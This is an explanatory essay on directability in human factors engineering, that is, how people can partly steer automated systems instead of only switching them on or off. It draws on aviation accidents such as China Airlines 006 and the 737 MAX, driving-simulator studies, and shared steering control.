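# Directability: designing automation that people can steer rather than only switch on or off

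## What it means to be able to direct an automated system

Directability is how easily a person can redirect an automated system while it keeps working. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people and machines work together. It grew out of research on airliner cockpits, operating rooms and control rooms, where the people in charge of a machine could sometimes see that it was doing the wrong thing but had no good way to correct it except to switch it off. Researchers have since applied the idea to cars, robots and AI agents. They usually contrast it with on/off control, where the automation does either all of a function or none of it. Graded control is any means of changing part of what the automation does, or how much it does, without disengaging it.

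Cruise control shows the difference between steering an automated system and only switching it on or off. Suppose a car can hold a steady speed and slow by itself behind a slower vehicle, but the driver has only one button to control the system. Pressing it makes the car hold its current speed, and pressing it again, or touching either pedal, cancels the system. The manufacturer has fixed the following gap at 1.5 seconds, or about 46 metres at 110 km/h. When it starts to rain, the driver wants 2.5 seconds, or about 76 metres, but she can't adjust the gap. She can either accept 46 metres or cancel the system and control both speed and distance with her foot for the rest of the journey, even though she only wanted a longer gap.

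The second car has a switch for the speed, another for the gap, and an accelerator that overrides the system for a moment without cancelling it. When it starts to rain, the driver widens the gap and changes nothing else. Later, a lorry drifts towards her lane and she wants to pass it quickly. She presses the accelerator and the car goes up to 120. When she lifts her foot, it returns to 110 with the wider gap still in place. She can act on information the system lacks (that the road is wet, and that the lorry driver probably hasn't seen her) while leaving the routine control of speed and distance to the system.

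Both drivers can cancel whenever they like, so they have the same authority. Authority here means the power to determine what the car does, even against the automation's input. But the first driver has no way to use that authority in small amounts.

### "Strong, silent, difficult to direct"

In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report for NASA, Woods and Sarter (1998) argued for automation that people can steer. A "going sour" accident is one in which the crew and the automation together turn a small, recoverable problem into a disaster. David Woods of Ohio State University and Nadine Sarter of the University of Illinois had by then studied crews flying automated airliners in full-mission simulators, drawn on surveys and incident reports, and served on a Federal Aviation Administration team that examined the interface between crews and flight decks.

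Pilots and instructors reportedly described cockpit automation that was "strong but sometimes silent and difficult to direct when time is short". Woods calls such machines "strong, silent, difficult to direct". The automation is strong because it can change what the aircraft does without a new instruction from the crew. It is silent because the crew can see little of what it is doing or about to do. It is difficult to direct because a pilot who wants it to do something else has to work out how, often while busy with other work.

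The complaints that Woods and Sarter collected, extending an earlier list by the researcher Earl Wiener, divide in the same way. Some are about seeing ("What is it doing now?", "Why did it do this?") and others are about directing ("How do I stop this machine from doing this?"). Woods and Sarter acknowledge that they paraphrased what people told them in different settings, so the complaints show what sort of trouble pilots had but not how common each one was. Sidney Dekker and Woods, writing in 2024, still test redirection by two questions: how do I get it to do what I want, and how do I stop it doing this? The single-button cruise control does badly on both, because the driver can't make the car follow at 76 metres and can stop it following at 46 metres only by stopping everything else it does for her.

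One item on the pilots' list is "I know there is some way to get it to do what I want." The flight computer had a mode (a setting that determines how the automation behaves and how it interprets a person's inputs) that would have done the job, but the pilot could not find it in time. A machine can offer many ways to change its behaviour and still be hard to direct, which is why the definition of directability includes how easily a person can redirect the system.

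In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) use the term "directability" for users' ability to redirect a machine's activities "fluently" when they see a need to intervene. They argue that designers must build directability and observability into automation from the beginning. They also criticize the habit of tracing every failure to human error, and argue that many automated systems work only because resourceful people make up for uncommunicative and uncooperative machines.

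"Team player" has a precise meaning in this literature. *Ten challenges for making automation a 'team player' in joint human-agent activity* (2020), a summary of a 2004 paper by Gary Klein and colleagues, lists what any joint activity requires, whether the partners are people or machines. They must be able to predict each other, have common ground (shared knowledge and assumptions), and be open to each other's influence as the activity unfolds. Directability is the last of these requirements. A flight computer that works well but cannot be redirected halfway through a job is hard to work with, as is a colleague who cannot take a suggestion.

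### The argument against "either you do it or I'll do it"

Woods and Sarter begin with a person who has already noticed that the machine is going wrong. Designers put much effort into getting people to that point, with better displays and explanations of the machine's reasoning. But a person who can say exactly what is wrong with the machine's solution is not much better off than before if her only remedy is takeover (disengaging the automation and doing its task by hand).

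As a remedy, designers commonly propose letting the person interrupt and take over the problem entirely. Woods and Sarter object that this leaves a system with only two states, fully automatic and fully manual, so the person and machine never work on the problem together. They compare such a system to a colleague whose only offer is "either you do it or I'll do it".

When automation can only be switched on or off, either the machine or the person does the whole job. The machine does it without what the person knows, and automation of this kind is brittle, meaning that it can fail badly in situations its designers didn't foresee. People take over when a situation is already difficult or getting worse, and they then have to handle it without the machine's computing power.

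Suppose a program plans a diversion around a storm and picks an airport where the captain knows the only de-icing truck has broken down. Under on/off control, he can either accept a bad airport or reject the whole plan and work out the route, fuel and weather himself. He wants to rule out that airport and have the program plan again, so that the new plan uses both his knowledge of the airport and the program's calculations for everything else.

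So people need ways to correct part of the work. For Woods and Sarter, this includes both detailed and general control. Sometimes a person will want to control one portion of a problem closely, down to which decisions the machine makes and in what order. At other times she will want only to make a general correction to a solution already in progress. In both cases the automation keeps doing the task while she directs it.

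The argument's logic seems hard to fault, provided that the person knows something the machine doesn't. The evidence offered for it is weaker. Woods and Sarter say that earlier work in space operations, electronic troubleshooting and aviation has shown the two-state arrangement to be a poor one for expert systems, cockpit automation and flight-path planners, but at that point they name no studies and give no figures. The argument also doesn't address the fact that graded control gives a mistaken person more ways to spoil a good plan.

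Every new means of partial control also risks adding to the accumulation of modes, features and options that Woods and Sarter blame for much of pilots' trouble. Somebody added each of these for a sensible local reason. Airlines teach only a "basic" set of modes in training and disagree about which modes are basic, and modes that achieve the same purpose have different names on different flight decks. Woods and Sarter concede that accommodating all the kinds of correction a person might want is difficult and takes careful, repeated analysis of users' goals and situations.

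Pilots may not use even a good off switch, though. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that "the most important thing to learn is when to click it off", which suggests that pilots don't do this naturally. Incident reports showed crews staying too long in a mode that wasn't doing what they intended when they could have switched to something more direct. According to Woods and Sarter, a pilot who has to explain why he didn't turn the automation off typically says that it wasn't doing what it should, so he tried to get it to do what he had programmed. People try to redirect automation whether or not its designers have made that easy. This could be a reason to make it easy, or a sign that trying to redirect it takes time the crew needs.

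### Why the person also has to see

Observability is how easily a person can see what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Directability depends on it because a person can't sensibly correct a process she can't follow. Woods and Sarter use the term to refer to the mental work a person must do to get meaning out of data, so having the data on a display is not enough. Their critical test is whether the display helps people notice more than they were looking for.

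Woods and Sarter's example of failure is the row of flight mode annunciations, the short indications on a pilot's main display that give the automation's current modes. The information is there, but one pilot complained that it is easy to miss a change without staring at the display, and Woods and Sarter doubt that telling crews to look harder will help. Their example of success is the moving map, which shows the aircraft's present position and coming route in one picture that a pilot can check at a glance. They wanted an equally good display for the vertical path but thought it would be much harder to design.

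In Woods and Sarter's studies, crews usually discovered a misunderstanding with the automation when the aircraft did something unexpected, rather than from the displays. For example, it might fly past the point where the descent should have begun or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then the crew had less time to correct the problem. The researchers found such surprises most likely when three conditions combined: automation that acts without an immediately preceding instruction, gaps in the user's understanding of how it works, and weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the pilots also could not work out what was happening to their aircraft.

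Automation can hide a problem by compensating for it. If ice builds up unevenly or an engine falters, one side of the aircraft produces less lift than the other. An autopilot can correct for this so smoothly that the crew notices nothing until the autopilot nears its limit. A human copilot would mention that the aircraft was getting hard to hold. Woods and Sarter want displays that similarly indicate when the automation is having difficulty or taking extreme action. They add that an alarm that goes off whenever the automation does anything would be no better than having no alarm.

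Mode errors show most clearly how the two properties depend on each other. In a mode error, a person gives an input that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Suppose the second cruise control had a single lever that changed the speed in one mode and the gap in the other. A driver who wants more distance pushes the lever up while the system is in speed mode, and the car accelerates towards the vehicle ahead. She had graded control and used it promptly, but her correction made things worse because she had lost track of the mode. Directability without observability can therefore be more dangerous than having no partial control.

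### From a slight correction to a full stop

People can influence working automation in many ways, which can usefully be ordered by how much of the work they leave to the machine, from nearly all to none.

| Form of influence | Example |
|---|---|
| Adjust a value | The driver lowers the set speed from 110 to 100 km/h |
| Set a limit | An operator marks off an area that a robot may not enter |
| Change a goal | A pilot gives the flight computer a new destination |
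| Edit a plan | A pilot deletes one waypoint from the route and keeps the rest |
| Add one's own input | The driver presses the accelerator while cruise control stays on |
| Take over one function | A pilot works the throttles by hand while the autopilot steers |
| Take over everything | A pilot disengages all of the automation and flies |
| Stop | An operator halts a robot arm where it is |

The table's order is approximate. A new destination may change an aircraft's behaviour far more than a small adjustment to the controls, and it comes earlier only because the machine still works out how to get there. On/off control offers only the last entry, stopping, which isn't always possible. A robot arm can usually freeze in mid-task without harm, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying, so if its automation stops, someone else has to take over.

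One machine can offer several of these at once. In the late 1970s, the Man-Machine Systems Laboratory at MIT was already developing such a system, SUPERMAN, to control a remote manipulator arm. The operator built up a string of commands, for example to take a nut off a bolt and put it in a box. A dial set the force of the grip, and an edit command let the operator change, insert, duplicate or delete a line. At certain points while the arm was carrying out the string, the operator could press a different button to send it down another branch of the program. The operator could also take over at once by pulling on the control stick, or press a stop button that froze everything until the operator signalled what should happen next. Even in this simple setting, taking over was the awkward part, because the operator's control arm and the working arm might be in different positions when control switched.

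### What a level of automation leaves open

From the same laboratory came the best-known way of describing how automated a system is. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were reviewing the remote control of underwater vehicles, especially their manipulators and sensors. A common view at the time was that a system was either automated or it wasn't. Against this they proposed ten levels of automation, positions on a scale that runs from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything. In paraphrase:

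1. The person does the whole job, up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it.
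7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports what it did only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and itself determines whether to report.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

People disagree about whether such scales help designers. For directability, the specific problem is that no level specifies whether a person can change part of an action while it is under way. The levels specify who selects the action, who approves it and who is told about it afterwards. From level 7 upwards, they differ mostly in what the computer reports, which is closer to observability.

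Both cruise controls adjust the car's speed without needing the driver's approval and show the driver that they are on, so both belong somewhere around level 7. Yet one is far easier to direct than the other, even though the equipment and the level are the same.

A low level of automation doesn't guarantee that a person can direct the system, either. At level 5, the diversion planner could propose a complete route and wait for the captain's approval. Even with that authority, the captain would face exactly the choice that Woods and Sarter objected to if the screen had only an "accept" and a "reject" button and rejecting meant planning by hand. A level 7 planner would be easier to direct if it started on its route at once but let him strike out an airport at any time and replanned around it.

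The level of automation still matters somewhat. At level 6 the person has time to stop an action before it happens. From level 7 upwards that time is not guaranteed, so a person who wants to redirect a fast process may be too late. But a more capable machine doesn't necessarily need less direction. Johnson and Vera (2019) argue that the need for collaborative skills grows with the intelligence of the system, though they admit that this seems counterintuitive. Cars illustrate one possible reason. A driver whose car only holds its speed can steer out from behind a lorry without touching the cruise control. If the car also steers, and her only control is a cancel button, she has to take over all the driving to change lanes.

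## Why on/off control fails under time pressure

Having to take over all the driving just to change lanes is a nuisance on a quiet road, but it becomes dangerous when something has already gone wrong. The danger often builds gradually. At first the automation compensates for a growing fault, so nobody notices it. As the trouble gets worse, the people in charge have more and more to attend to. Then the automation reaches its limit, or somebody disengages it, and a person has to take over a system that is no longer working normally.

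### How a slow fault becomes a sudden one

A controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. In a hypothetical example, a controller keeps a tank of liquid at 80°C by adjusting a steam valve, which is normally about 40% open. Over several weeks, scale builds up on the heating coil, so the same amount of steam warms the liquid less, and the controller opens the valve to 60%, then 80%, then 95%. The temperature stays at 80°C, so an operator watching it sees nothing wrong. Once the valve is fully open, the controller can't add more steam and the liquid starts to cool, so a fault that developed over weeks looks to the operator as if it began a few minutes ago.

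In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by working against it, so that the trend appears only when it is beyond control. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, rather than copy the "graceful degradation", or gradual worsening under strain, that engineers at the time listed as an advantage of people over machines. She also wanted these systems to watch for unusual movement in whatever they were controlling. In the tank, the system would raise an alert about the valve while the temperature was still normal.

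Woods and Sarter call what happens next a bumpy transfer of control. The crew take over too late, or unprepared for what they find, and the aircraft lurches away from its path. An alarm that sounds when the automation reaches its limit doesn't help much, because designers tend to set it to sound too late or too early. An alarm at 98% would leave the tank's operator almost no time, and an alarm at 50% might go off every cold morning. Woods and Sarter prefer feedback that becomes stronger in stages as the automation works harder.

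Meanwhile, the operator has more work to do. Woods and Sarter's escalation principle is that the greater the trouble in a process, or the faster events move, the more information people have to handle to cope. Normally the operator only has to glance at the tank occasionally. When it starts to cool, the operator has to find out why, check that the thermometer is right, work out how the cold liquid will affect the process further down the line, and warn the people there. Any effort the automation requires, such as finding the right screen or remembering which mode it is in, adds to this work. Woods and Sarter use Earl Wiener's term "clumsy automation" for machines that need the most attention when people are busiest.

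A person who takes over from a machine has to do its job on top of everything else they are doing. Experiments that Bainbridge reviewed suggest that this extra work is hardest to handle when people are already busy. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complicated cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots dealing with an emergency in the aircraft planned in more depth when the autopilot was on, perhaps because it left them free to think. A pilot who has to disengage the autopilot to correct one thing during such an emergency loses that freedom.

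Bainbridge also pointed out that a person usually takes over because something is wrong, so the process will probably need unusual handling. The person should therefore be more skilled and less busy than average. But taking over makes her busier, and she may be out of practice if she has spent months watching a machine do the work.

### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985 a Boeing 747 was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet with 274 people on board. The outermost engine on its right wing lost power, and a few minutes later the aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses the flight recorder to reconstruct what the autopilot and the captain had done.

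When an engine on the right wing stops, the engines on the left push that side forward and the aircraft tends to turn and roll to the right. Pilots correct this mainly with the rudder. This autopilot couldn't move the rudder, so it kept the wings level with the control surfaces on the wings, which meant turning the captain's control wheel to the left. As the aircraft slowed, it needed increasing amounts of this correction.

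| Time | Control wheel | Aircraft's bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9° left | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | about 20° left; captain disengages the autopilot | 64° right |

Until about 10:14 the wings were almost level, and the heading had changed by only about 4 degrees in three minutes. Apart from the falling airspeed, the only sign in the cockpit that the situation was getting worse was the control wheel, which was turning further left with nobody's hands on it. The captain did not normally include the wheel in his instrument scan. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

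However, the masking ended before the captain disengaged the autopilot. From 10:13:43 the autopilot could not correct any further, and over the next 67 seconds the aircraft rolled to the right with the autopilot still on. The instrument showing the bank was directly beside the airspeed indicator, but the captain was watching only the airspeed.

The crew had a lot to do by then. The flight engineer was trying to work out what had happened to the engine, and the captain told him to restart it, although the maximum altitude for a restart was 30,000 feet. The first officer was asking air traffic control for permission to descend. Controllers gave it at 10:15:01, but nobody on the aircraft acknowledged it or answered the controllers' next six calls over the following minute and a half.

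Taking over made things worse at first. The captain disengaged the autopilot to lower the nose faster and regain speed. The control wheel went back to the centre within three or four seconds, and the aircraft kept rolling to the right and dropped into cloud. Ten seconds after taking over, the captain had the wheel turned 59° to the right, and he took another seven seconds to turn it hard to the left. He no longer knew which way up the aircraft was, and he thought the instruments that showed this had failed. The aircraft lost 10,310 feet in the first 33 seconds and rolled through a complete circle. He regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft had come out of the cloud and he could see the horizon. Two people were seriously injured, and large parts of the tail had broken off.

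The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, and listed his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause. It thought he should have disengaged the autopilot as soon as the engine lost power. Flying by hand, he would have felt how much correction the aircraft needed. He had more than three minutes to act, and the same engine had lost power on two earlier flights without the same result. A defender of on/off control could fairly argue that the switch was adequate and the crew used it too late.

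The autopilot wasn't purely on/off either. About 20 seconds before disengaging it, the captain had released it from holding its altitude and used a small wheel to make it lower the nose. This was graded control, but it addressed the wrong problem. Boeing's training manual also told pilots to trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred before disengaging the autopilot. That was the kind of partial correction the captain needed, but he didn't make it because he hadn't noticed the control wheel's position. The accident is therefore strong evidence about silent compensation and late takeover, but much weaker evidence that more ways to direct the autopilot would have saved the flight, since the captain didn't use the one that mattered.

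### The cutout switches on the 737 MAX

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the automation itself was at fault, and switching it off took away something the pilots needed. Lion Air 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft had the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to *ethiopian 302 final report*, Flightradar24's article about the official findings, Boeing added MCAS to make the MAX handle like the previous 737, so that pilots moving between the two would need little extra training.

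MCAS lowers the nose by tilting the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, when a sensor indicates that the nose is too high relative to the oncoming air. In both accidents, one sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. It could stop after ten seconds and start again five seconds later, for as long as the false reading lasted.

The pilots could resist by pulling back on the control column, which moves the hinged flaps on the stabilizer. Pulling back also interrupts most automatic nose-down trim (the stabilizer's setting), but according to the *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* it does not interrupt MCAS. They could also tilt the stabilizer back with the electric trim switches on the column, but MCAS moved it faster than these switches did, and then started again. Finally, two cutout switches between the seats stopped MCAS, but they also disabled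 the pilots' electric trim, so the pilots had to move the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand.

Earlier 737s gave pilots finer control over electric trim than the MAX did. According to Satcom Guru's *stabilizer trim* (2018), a post on a blog about aircraft systems, pilots of the previous generation could cut out a runaway command from the autopilot and keep their own electric trim. Satcom Guru's *connecting dots from command to action* (2019) explains that one switch on the older aircraft cut out the main electric trim and the other cut out the autopilot's trim. On the MAX, these became "primary" and "backup" switches, and pilots could no longer cut out the automatic trim while keeping their own. The 2019 post attributes the redesign partly to MCAS and partly to reasons its author could not identify.

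No procedure had ever told pilots to use the older switch to cut out the autopilot's trim alone, so a crew under pressure might not have thought of it. Satcom Guru still considers that a better choice than falling back on the trim wheel would have been. The switch would have let the pilots take over one function, the trim, while the electric motor still did the heavy work.

The trim wheel can be extremely hard to turn when pilots need it most. Satcom Guru (2019) explains that when the stabilizer is tilted far nose-down and the pilots are pulling back to hold the nose up, the two loads combine on the screw that moves the stabilizer. To make the wheel easier to turn, the pilots have to stop pulling, which lets the aircraft dive when it may already be close to the ground.

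The Ethiopian crew faced this problem. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, they cut out the trim at about 05:40:37 UTC, after the first officer suggested it. The switches worked, and AVweb's article on the preliminary findings, *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance*, describes a further automatic command that did not move the stabilizer. But the stabilizer was still in a nose-down position, and both pilots were pulling on their columns. Just over a minute after the cutout, the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said that it wasn't, and asked whether he could trim manually.

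The crew could not move the stabilizer back by hand, so they switched the electric trim back on. This also reactivated MCAS, which pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

In their final report, the Ethiopian investigators named the repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS as the most probable cause, along with its "unrecoverable activation system". They also listed Boeing's failure to cover MCAS in its training or give crews procedures for it. The AVweb article's headline shows that people also disagreed about whether the pilots had followed Boeing's guidance. The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed, so the argument about the cutout switches rests mainly on the second accident. In that accident, the crew found the off switch and it turned off the faulty function, but they still could not recover the aircraft.

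### Why people wait too long to take over

The captain of China Airlines 006 didn't see the problem in time. Even people who do see a problem may leave it alone if the only remedy is to do the whole job themselves.

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates why. Let e be the size of the machine's error, such as how far a car has strayed from the middle of its lane. Leaving the error alone does harm c·e², where c sets how much errors matter, so doubling the error quadruples the harm. Intervening removes the error but imposes a burden, K, which includes the effort of intervening and the extra work that follows. A person gains by intervening only if c·e² is greater than K, which means e must be greater than √(K/c).

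If c is 1, the burden of a takeover is 9, and the burden of a small nudge is 1, a driver who can only take over should do so when e is greater than √9, or 3. A driver who can nudge should act when e is greater than 1. Between 1 and 3, the first driver puts up with errors that the second corrects. At an error of 2, for instance, the harm is 4, which a nudge would remove with a burden of 1 and a takeover with a burden of 9. The first driver isn't being lazy or careless by doing nothing, because a takeover would be a greater burden than the harm it would prevent.

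If the error grows by 0.1 every second, the nudge comes after 10 seconds and the takeover after 30. The escalation principle widens this gap, because a takeover becomes harder as things get worse. If we include this by adding e²/2 to both thresholds, the takeover is worthwhile only when e² is greater than 9 + e²/2, at an error of about 4.2. The driver with the on/off switch now waits about 42 seconds before taking over, 12 seconds longer than before. The nudge comes after about 14 seconds, a delay of only 4.

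The model leaves out foresight. A driver who expects the error to keep growing is better off taking over early, before it becomes serious, and good training presumably teaches this. The model also assumes that the driver judges the error correctly and that a nudge always helps.

### What drivers did in the Stanford simulator

Mok, Johns and colleagues tested something close to this in *Take the Wheel* (2016). In earlier work they had noticed that people in automated cars disliked small mistakes, such as drifting from the middle of the lane, but never asked to take back control. The researchers suspected that these people wanted to give the car a quick "nudge", and designed the experiment to find out.

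Forty adults, with an average age of 26, sat in a real car in front of a wraparound screen. The car drove itself for about 12 minutes. It drove perfectly for half of the drivers, but for the other half it weaved within its lane four times, for ten seconds each, at either 35 or 70 miles per hour. All the drivers could take over by pressing a button on the steering wheel. Half of each group could also "influence" the car by gripping the wheel, and when they let go the automation carried on. This made four conditions of ten people each.

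Nine of the ten drivers who could influence the weaving car intervened at least once, and all nine began by gripping the wheel. Five of the ten who could only take over intervened, and four of those five gripped the wheel first, although the researchers had told them that only the button would disable the automation. Drivers who left the car alone said afterwards that it hadn't been driving badly enough to turn off. One called the weaving "bearable" because the car stayed between the lines.

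These results fit the cost model well. Mok and colleagues point out that gripping a wheel is about as easy as pressing a button, so physical effort can't explain the difference. They think the prospect of having to drive again put drivers off.

The evidence is thin, though. A chi-squared test of the difference between nine and five gave a p-value of 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance, but that test is unreliable for such small groups. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives about 0.14 for the same counts. The researchers had also told participants that they were helping to train the car and should let it do most of the driving. This was a sensible way to ensure people experienced the weaving, but it may have discouraged takeovers in particular.

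A second study, with 20 high school students and 20 people aged 60 to 77, did not find the same effect. Seven of the teenagers intervened when they could influence the weaving car, and six when they could only take over. Three of the older drivers intervened in each condition. Across all three age groups, 19 drivers intervened when they could influence the car and 14 when they could only take over, out of roughly 30 in each condition. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

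The older drivers had noticed the weaving, but many trusted the car, and on average they rated its driving above their own. Their trust may be a different reason for doing nothing. In the model, it would lower the harm a person expects from the error, and making it easier to intervene wouldn't change that expectation much. Some of the teenagers said they hadn't noticed any poor driving.

The tendency to reach for the wheel held up better in the second study, where three teenagers and four older drivers who had only the button tried to steer first. One turned the disconnected wheel almost 90 degrees and held it there. Many others in these age groups went straight to the button. Reaching for the wheel is still common enough to worry a designer, because a driver who is turning a disconnected wheel believes he is correcting the car and loses the time in which he could have pressed the button.

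It is also unclear what the experiment compared. A driver gripping the wheel had full control of the steering, accelerator and brake, so she never steered together with the machine. "Influence" was a short takeover that ended automatically when she let go. The result could mean that drivers want partial control, or only that they want a switch that is easy to use and undo.

### Whether a smoother switch would be enough

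If people need only an easier switch, designers could keep on/off control and improve the changeover. Mok and colleagues found a sign that the changeover matters. Drivers who could influence the car rated its automated driving as less safe than did drivers who could only take over, and the researchers think this was probably because the car made a sharp correction when the driver let go of the wheel.

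Control engineers have a standard way of avoiding such jolts, called bumpless transfer. Many industrial controllers are proportional-integral controllers, which calculate their output by adding two terms:

u = Kp·e + I

Here u is the output, such as how far a valve is open, and e is the error, the gap between the target and the measurement. Kp is a fixed number that sets how strongly the controller reacts to the present error. The integral term, I, adds up past errors, so it keeps growing while the measurement stays below the target. In the scaled-up tank, the integral term gradually opened the valve to 95% while the temperature remained normal.

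Now imagine that the tank's operator has been working the valve by hand. She has it at 40%, the liquid is 3 degrees below the target, and Kp is 2. The controller still has an integral term of 55, left over from before she took over. If she switches back to automatic, the output becomes 2 × 3 + 55, or 61%, and the valve jumps by 21 points. Bumpless transfer prevents this by choosing a new integral term at the moment of switching:

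I = u − Kp·e = 40 − 2 × 3 = 34

The output is then 6 + 34, or 40%, where she left it, and the controller adjusts the valve gradually from there. When she switches from automatic to manual, the hand control starts from the controller's last output.

This works well for the valve because the number 34 gives the controller all the history it needs to carry on. But an operator who takes over needs to know how the process has been behaving, what the automation has been doing about it and what is likely to happen next, and a smooth start doesn't give her that information.

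When the captain of China Airlines 006 disengaged the autopilot, the control wheel swung back to the centre. Engineers call this a bump. A bumpless system would have held the wheel about 20° to the left, but a slightly larger correction had already been failing to stop the roll for over a minute, and by then the aircraft was banked at 64°. The captain would still have thought that his problem was airspeed. A smooth handover might even make a person slower to realize that something is wrong, because a jolt is a sign that the automation had been making a large correction.

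How long a person needs depends on what she has to do. The fastest times come from drivers responding to an alarm. In a 2015 on-road study by Blanco and colleagues for the US road safety agency, summarized by Mok and colleagues, drivers reacted to warnings of imminent danger in less than a second and regained control in less than three. A car at 110 km/h travels about 92 metres in three seconds. Those drivers had been alerted that they were needed, and regaining control doesn't mean that they understood the situation. The captain of China Airlines 006 had his hands on the controls at once but was still working out which way to turn them 17 seconds later.

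Drivers may also be less ready to take over than an alert test subject. During a ride of about 12 minutes in the Stanford simulator, 8 of the 20 people whose car drove perfectly closed their eyes for more than a second at a time, compared with none of the 20 whose car weaved.

The process operators Bainbridge described needed a long time to prepare to take control. Those who controlled a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They built up a set of predictions and decisions about the process, including what they would do next, which takes time however good the displays are. An operator who has to act quickly after a takeover can use only minimal information. Bainbridge also cites Ephrath and Young's observation that people need time to change from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose the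 moment themselves.

Muslim and Itoh (2018), in *A theoretical framework for designing human-centered automotive automation systems*, argue that a better way of handing over control can help even if the machine has the final say. In one of their examples, a car that detects an obstacle first adds to the driver's own braking or steering, and takes over completely only if the driver still fails to respond. Their proposal is a design framework and doesn't settle how well such a system would work. But the improvement in it comes from adding graded control between on and off, so that the driver is still driving during those steps and can feel what the machine is doing.

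A plain switch is sometimes good enough. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. She thought manual shutdown was also usable if the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that develop within a few seconds, as they can in some nuclear reactors, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. When failures develop at an intermediate speed, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they are automatic. For failures that require more actions than a person can carry out in the time available, Bainbridge moved beyond on/off control and proposed that the machine perform some of the actions and a highly practised operator the rest.

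## Person and machine steering the same control together

The drivers in the Stanford simulator who "influenced" their car had full control until they let go of the wheel. In shared control, a person and a machine act on the same control at once. In haptic shared control of a car, a motor applies a force to the steering wheel that the driver can feel and push against. In traded control, the person and the machine take turns having full control. Sheridan and Verplank drew this distinction in 1978, but people still confuse the terms. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020), a review of more than 200 works, swaps the two definitions.

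### A wheel on a spring

In the simplest kind of haptic shared control, the motor behaves like a spring. The automation calculates a target angle for the wheel, θa. If the wheel is at some other angle, θ, the motor turns it towards the target with a torque, or turning force, of

τ = K(θa − θ)

K is the stiffness of the spring. The further the wheel is from the target, the harder the motor pushes.

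The driver can push too, with a torque τh. If we ignore every other force on the wheel, it settles where the two torques cancel out:

K(θa − θ) + τh = 0, so θ = θa + τh/K

Suppose the automation is steering straight ahead and the driver wants to hold the wheel 6 degrees to the left, away from a lorry. If K is 0.5 newton metres (N·m) per degree, she needs 3 N·m. On a wheel 38 cm across, that is like hanging a 1.6 kg bag from the rim. If K is 0.1, she needs only 0.6 N·m, or about 320 grams at the rim.

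The stiffness therefore sets how much authority the machine has. A designer can choose a low K so that the driver can easily override the machine, or a high K so that the machine holds its course if the driver bumps the wheel by accident. In either case, the driver can change what the car does without having to cross a threshold. Moving the wheel by 1 degree takes a sixth of the effort of moving it by 6, whereas a takeover requires the same effort however small the correction.

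A real wheel has other forces on it. The tyres tend to pull it back to the centre, which we can treat as a second spring of stiffness S. The wheel then settles at

θ = (K·θa + τh)/(K + S)

Suppose a bend needs 10 degrees of steering, S is 0.1, and the driver's hands are off the wheel, so τh is zero. A stiff K of 0.5 turns the wheel to 8.3 degrees, but a K of 0.1 turns it to only 5, and the car runs wide. Designers can add torque to make up for the tyres, but gentle guidance of this simple kind can't drive the car by itself.

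*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes a simulator study by Mulder and colleagues in which the automation guided the steering with fairly small forces. When drivers let go of the wheel, the car stayed on the road but kept to its lane rather poorly. When drivers held the wheel, they and the automation together did better than either did alone.

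The spring returns the wheel to θa when the driver relaxes. She can push briefly to keep away from one lorry, but if she wants to drive on the left of her lane for the next ten kilometres, she has to keep pushing the whole way. To make the change last, the automation has to use her push to update its own target. De Winter and colleagues cite work by Scholtens and others in which drivers' corrections can update the path that the automation follows.

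### The horse and its rider

In 2003, Frank Flemisch and colleagues proposed the relationship between a horse and its rider as a model for vehicle automation. The rider chooses the destination, but the horse will avoid a tree without being told. Each can feel through the reins and saddle what the other is doing. De Winter and colleagues attribute the model's appeal to this two-way exchange of forces, through which horse and rider learn each other's limits and habits over time.

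The rider can also vary how closely she directs the horse. She determines nearly every step with tight reins, while with loose reins the horse follows the path on its own and she intervenes only when she wants something different. In the spring model, tight reins correspond roughly to a low K, because the driver's input dominates, and loose reins to a higher K. A driver might want tight reins in a narrow street and loose ones on a motorway. A rider with loose reins is still holding them, so she can tighten them without first having to find out what the horse is doing.

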